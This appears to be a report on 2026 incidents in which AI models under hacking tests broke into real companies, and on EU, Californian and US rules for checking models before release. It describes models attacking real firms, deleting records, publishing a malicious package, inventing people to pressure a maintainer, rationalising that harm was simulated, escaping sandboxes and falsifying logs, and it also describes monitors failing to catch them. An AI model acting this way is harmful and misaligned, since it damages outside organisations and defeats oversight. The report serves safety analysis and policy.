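OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth in records that the first search had missed.

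All four cases involved tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. In its prompts, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information.

| Version of Claude | What it did | How it ended |
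|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, an early version | Broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found the records in August |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | The model did not stop in any of the runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software library; 15 outside systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's database | The library's security systems removed the package in under an hour |
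| An internal research model | Could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Any count of such incidents is therefore a minimum, although Anthropic later searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

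Irregular's tests also caused problems for other developers. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the hacked company's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague", and it leaves much of the case unexplained.

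Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Irregular had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one, on machines that were not supposed to be online. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped each time it identified that it had reached a real company. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July. Google's case became public about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

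### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its models to the internet so that they could download tools and have what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

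In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says several attempts failed only because a person was vigilant.

The test had no monitoring of its own. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

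These unauthorised actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of Anthropic's runs were probably sealed off properly, leaving the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the lower rate is not evidence that models behaved better in those tests. The 8% is a better guide to what can happen when a model has a hard task and an open connection, but it comes from one challenge, and some of the models found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

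### A faulty set-up or a faulty model?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The *harness* is the software that connects a model to its task, and an *alignment failure* means the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Irregular likewise told Reuters that the Meta case involved no escape from a sandbox. This explanation has considerable merit, because the prompts were wrong, realistic details are normal in such exercises, and properly sealed machines would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents.

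On 9 September, Anthropic revised its view, saying it had relied too heavily on the beliefs stated in the models' output. It now found two faults in the models' behaviour: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided everything was staged, partly because the date was in 2026. Researchers restarted the run from various points and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it generally went ahead and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

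Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 pieces of the evidence without the rest of the run, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since the copies presumably had not read the false statement that there was no internet access.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to. The internal research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic first presented as a hopeful sign, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

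AISI's test is further evidence against blaming the set-up alone, because AISI deliberately left the connection open. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of its 35 runs. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but in others the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still broke the rules.

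Each of Anthropic's incidents required both an open connection and a model that would attack, so fixing either problem would have prevented it. But OpenAI's case shows that a sufficiently persistent and skilled model can open the connection itself. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### What the checks had missed

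Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that its models might behave this badly. Its system cards had described milder examples of both faults, so the company knew about the hazard but not its severity. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real.

In a newly built simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they decided that the situation was fake.

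A training choice probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for giving up. The other had not, and it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing those tasks a mistake. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, people's preference for a version outweighed a weak warning sign. The sign was weaker for Mythos 5, so the decision was easier to defend at the time.

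Reading the models' reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had also misled the program. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the program flagged about 50%.

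AISI had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier, less capable models, and it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Boeing had similarly left its written safety assessment unchanged after making MCAS more powerful.

### Reviewing a test before it starts

Testing a dangerous ability is itself hazardous, and medical regulators have long treated trials in people as hazardous too. Before a company first tests a drug in people, it must submit its plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. An independent ethics committee must also approve the trial.

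Safety reviews can fail. In 2006 a regulator and an ethics committee approved a London trial in which researchers gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill. Experts then recommended giving a risky new drug to one volunteer and waiting before treating the next.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They cover some of the same ground:

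| | Drug trial | Anthropic's hacking tests before July 2026 | Anthropic's rules since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Reviewers examine the animal results and the plan | Anthropic relied largely on the sandbox being set up correctly | Testers check the isolation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable |
| Limits | The plan fixes the doses and who may take part | The prompt said there was no internet access but set no boundaries | The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed |
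| During the test | Doctors watch for side effects and can stop treatment | Mostly automated checks on a sample of records afterwards | A monitor ends any run that goes beyond its limits |
| Who can refuse permission | The regulator and the ethics committee | The developer and the tester | The developer and the tester |

The rules also require prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has set up the machine wrongly, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

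The last row of the table shows the largest remaining difference. The case for an outside reviewer is in one way stronger for AI, because volunteers in a drug trial agree to take the risk and the companies that Claude and Gemini attacked did not. Those companies were more like the neighbours of a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes, so the containment levels agreed at Asilomar are also a useful model. A quick review by someone who does not need the test finished would be a small burden compared with the harm of a break-in. The review would have to keep the test realistic, because a model that cannot use ordinary tools may seem less dangerous than it is.

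### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused some risky training for several weeks. It has since added a program that blocks a model's attempt to leave a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with wide access to records and staff.

AISI now requires a reason for each decision to allow internet access. It is also adding controls on what models can reach and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported such monitoring, warning that detection after an incident "will not be enough", as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems on its side.

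OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. Yet in late September the company disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

### Models that may be too dangerous to release

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). They said those models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping the most capable models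 for internal use only.

The sources are anonymous, and readers cannot tell from their number how many employees agree with them. But their account of models that are hard to contain fits what both companies had already published about the summer's incidents.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own detriment.

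The Hugging Face attack supports that last point, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. In August, a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned about the risks of using unreleased models internally, even if only for testing. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the tests developers publish may not represent the settings in which their models have been used. A system card published on release day comes too late to prevent harm during earlier months of internal use, so a model used this way needs a safety review before the company first uses it.

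## What the law requires before an AI model is released

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require the largest AI developers to look for certain severe harms themselves and report what they find. Neither the EU nor California makes developers wait for approval before releasing a general-purpose model, whereas an American drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new medicine. The two laws differ mainly in who can check a developer's work and what happens if the developer does it badly.

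### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems with a particular use and for the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or if it affects the safety of a product that already needs an independent safety check, as many medical devices do.

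The maker of a high-risk system must look for harm throughout the system's life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them by changing the design where it can and warning users about the risks that remain. These steps follow nearly the same order as those in the ISO/IEC guide. The law adds that foreseeable misuse includes what may happen when the system interacts with other AI systems.

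Before selling the system, the maker must test it against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, so the maker can't loosen them after seeing the results. For most uses on the list, the maker then judges its own compliance and signs a declaration. For many medical devices and other regulated products, an independent body must also agree that the system complies.

None of these duties applies yet. Makers of stand-alone systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the EU postponed the date to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Makers of AI that is part of a regulated product, which probably includes the sepsis alert for premature babies, have until 2 August 2028.

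### The most capable general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by red-teaming), reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

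The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. In simplified form, the code asks developers to:

1. List the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using research, experience with similar models, and records of incidents and near misses.
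2. Study where each risk comes from and decide which ones are systemic.
3. Add four risks that every developer must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
4. Write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.
5. Test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
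6. Compare the estimates with limits set beforehand, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable.
7. Report the results to the Commission, normally by the time of release.

This is a hazard analysis followed by tests, and requiring developers to assess the four specified risks makes it hard for them to overlook the best-known dangers. The weak point is that developers set the limits for their own models. Boeing's engineers also followed a sensible procedure, but they began by assigning the hazard too low a severity class.

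The code normally requires outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. A developer could claim that a few days with a filtered version of the model is appropriate access.

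Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules.

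### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The first major use of these powers may concern the break-ins during safety tests in 2026. By mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

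Some lawyers argue, with good grounds, that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers are still using only for research and development.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission would have a weak argument that tests in which models broke into real companies meet this definition, because most of the developers meant their models to stay in such a setting. It would have a better argument about models that were already on sale. The models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped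 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

Exempting research is reasonable, since scientists shouldn't have to file a compliance report before each experiment. But the exemption is based on the assumption that an unreleased model can't do much harm to outsiders, which the incidents of 2026 showed to be false.

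### What developers must publish in California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
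- publish a report when they release a new model, with summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report a *critical safety incident* to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

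A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evades control. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor the sexualised images made with Grok would come close to meeting this definition. The EU's code is broader, because developers must at least consider risks to fundamental rights.

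The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators, but the developer does not have to use any. The state cannot block a release. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the smallest such company's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

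The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. This could help when warnings are ignored, a problem that better testing can't fix.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public dispute came in February 2026, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the model was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

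OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Vague wording can benefit any company that writes the rules it must follow. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no ruling is known.

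The Hugging Face attack revealed a larger gap. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

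KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable because the test was meant to elicit hacking, but the agents also falsified some of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the official's conclusion implies that the state did not think it did.

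OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and the attorney general has opened an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public can't easily tell either, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential. The first anonymised report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027.

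*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules while AI is changing too fast for anyone to know which rules will work. That aim is sensible, but the most useful evidence of the first year came from companies that chose to disclose their incidents, and a more secretive company could have kept the same kind of attack from the state.

### Who checks, and who can stop a release

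The table compares the duties in both laws. The column for high-risk systems describes rules that do not yet apply.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California, large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for harms? | The maker | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks? | Usually the maker; an independent body for many regulated products | The Commission; normally also outside evaluators, under the code | Nobody has to check before release; the attorney general can investigate |
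| What evidence is required? | A risk analysis, and tests against thresholds fixed in advance | Evaluations, including red-teaming, and a report to the Commission under the code | Summaries of the assessments that the developer's own framework requires |
| Who can stop a release? | The maker, or the independent body where one is required; authorities can withdraw a product | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model but does not approve it in advance | Only the developer |

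### Whether outside evaluations change what companies do

Outside evaluators could make up for some of these weaknesses if companies acted on what they found. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Casper, Singh and colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies do. The researchers collected 449 reports on leading models from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company or model, by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

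For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and binding government action for only one.

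Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings that the study counts as having no response. It would count a company as not having responded if the company repaired a fault without announcing it, or announced the repair without mentioning the evaluator. Companies have reasons not to publicize repairs, especially of security flaws. The study is much better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies act than that companies ignore warnings, and this lack of information is a serious problem in itself. A hospital that uses a language model usually can't find out whether the company has fixed a known fault, whereas an airline can find this out about its aircraft.

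Some evaluations lead to changes. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The same year, OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that American government testers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day.

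Companies usually decide whether an outside evaluation happens. They either invite the evaluators or pay them, and they control the terms in both cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, Mission Local reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that companies themselves carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and funded some of the outside evaluators.

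Government testers have more expertise than most outsiders, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building its testing team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Testers sometimes get versions that the public does not, such as a model without its usual safeguards. Under these arrangements, they can advise a company to delay a model's release but cannot order it to.

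Even good access to a model reveals little about the company that developed it. Most outside evaluators have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Testing a finished copy of the model would not have shown that OpenAI's security team and its test team were failing to share what they knew. Evaluators working inside the company might have noticed, though the experience with Boeing suggests they should not be the company's own employees.

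### The case for approval before release

Under a system like the one for drugs, the developer would have to persuade a regulator that a model was safe enough before releasing it. Supporters argue that the burden of proof belongs with the developer. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on an online forum, criticizes current practice for letting companies proceed until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market without proving that it was harmful, because the law let her say that Merrell had not shown it was safe.

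Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to produce better evidence. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, developers' published test results often look worrying, and the companies usually don't explain why they consider them safe. A regulator could withhold approval until they did.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By approval regulation they mean a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the company must carry out. They found that a simple copy of drug regulation would fit advanced AI badly, for four reasons:

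- It is hard to define the product, which could be the model, an application built on it, or each new version.
- Regulators may not know enough about the possible harms to assign them probabilities.
- The harm may spread well beyond the person who uses the model, whereas a drug mainly endangers the patient.
- One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the result, so it is unclear who should apply for approval.

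Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work. They recommended learning from other forms of regulation and improving the tests, which would make some of these problems easier to solve.

The most serious difficulty is the lack of agreed tests. A drug trial has an *endpoint*, an outcome the researchers choose in advance, such as survival after five years. Nobody has an equivalent for the overall safety of a model that can write poems, software and medical advice. Regulators could set endpoints for particular dangers, such as whether a model breaks out of a sandbox, but the results would still be hard to interpret. By the rule of three, 1,000 test runs without an escape would show only that the escape rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. That is a weak guarantee for a model that will perform millions of tasks, and it assumes the model does not behave better when it recognises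 a test.

Models also change more often than drugs do. A tablet's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but OpenAI made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering with an update it considered subtle. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and an approval law would need a similar test. Companies would put off useful fixes if every small update needed approval, but they might release a significant update without approval if they could decide for themselves which ones were small.

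Delay also does harm, because a capable model may help doctors or find security flaws before criminals do. Lawmakers could limit the delay to 30 days, like the FDA's limit for reviewing first trials in people. That would do much less harm than a delay of years, which is how long a drug company spends on trials, but the regulator would need enough experts to read the evidence in time.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that laws should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring approval, because an approval law can let the regulator choose what evidence to ask for. The 1938 drug law, for example, did not mention nerve damage or pregnancy, but Kelsey asked about both when new information gave her a reason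 to.

Critics also worry that large companies would use approval to keep out smaller competitors. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may want both safety and an advantage, but its motives do not determine whether the rules are good. A revenue threshold like California's would protect start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

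These objections rule out a single test of whether a model is "safe". They are less persuasive against requiring approval that covers only a short list of severe dangers, with a firm deadline and an explanation of what result would count as a failure. Such approval would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, because it would not be meant to catch problems of that kind.

### Proposals in California and Congress

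In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new AI safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for *independent verification organisations*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 813 describes these as qualified auditors who can assess whether a model does more than the legal minimum.

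The state's recommendations of 18 November, which are not law, go much further. They would set common safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and development as well as at release, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

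Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, and had passed none of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, while leaving stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much the developer would have to do first:

| Proposal | Main difference |
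|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

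The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation because it would make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. All three proposals would let the government block a model, but that power only helps if the government discovers the danger in time. But approval at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal tests. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing such a danger, although most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.
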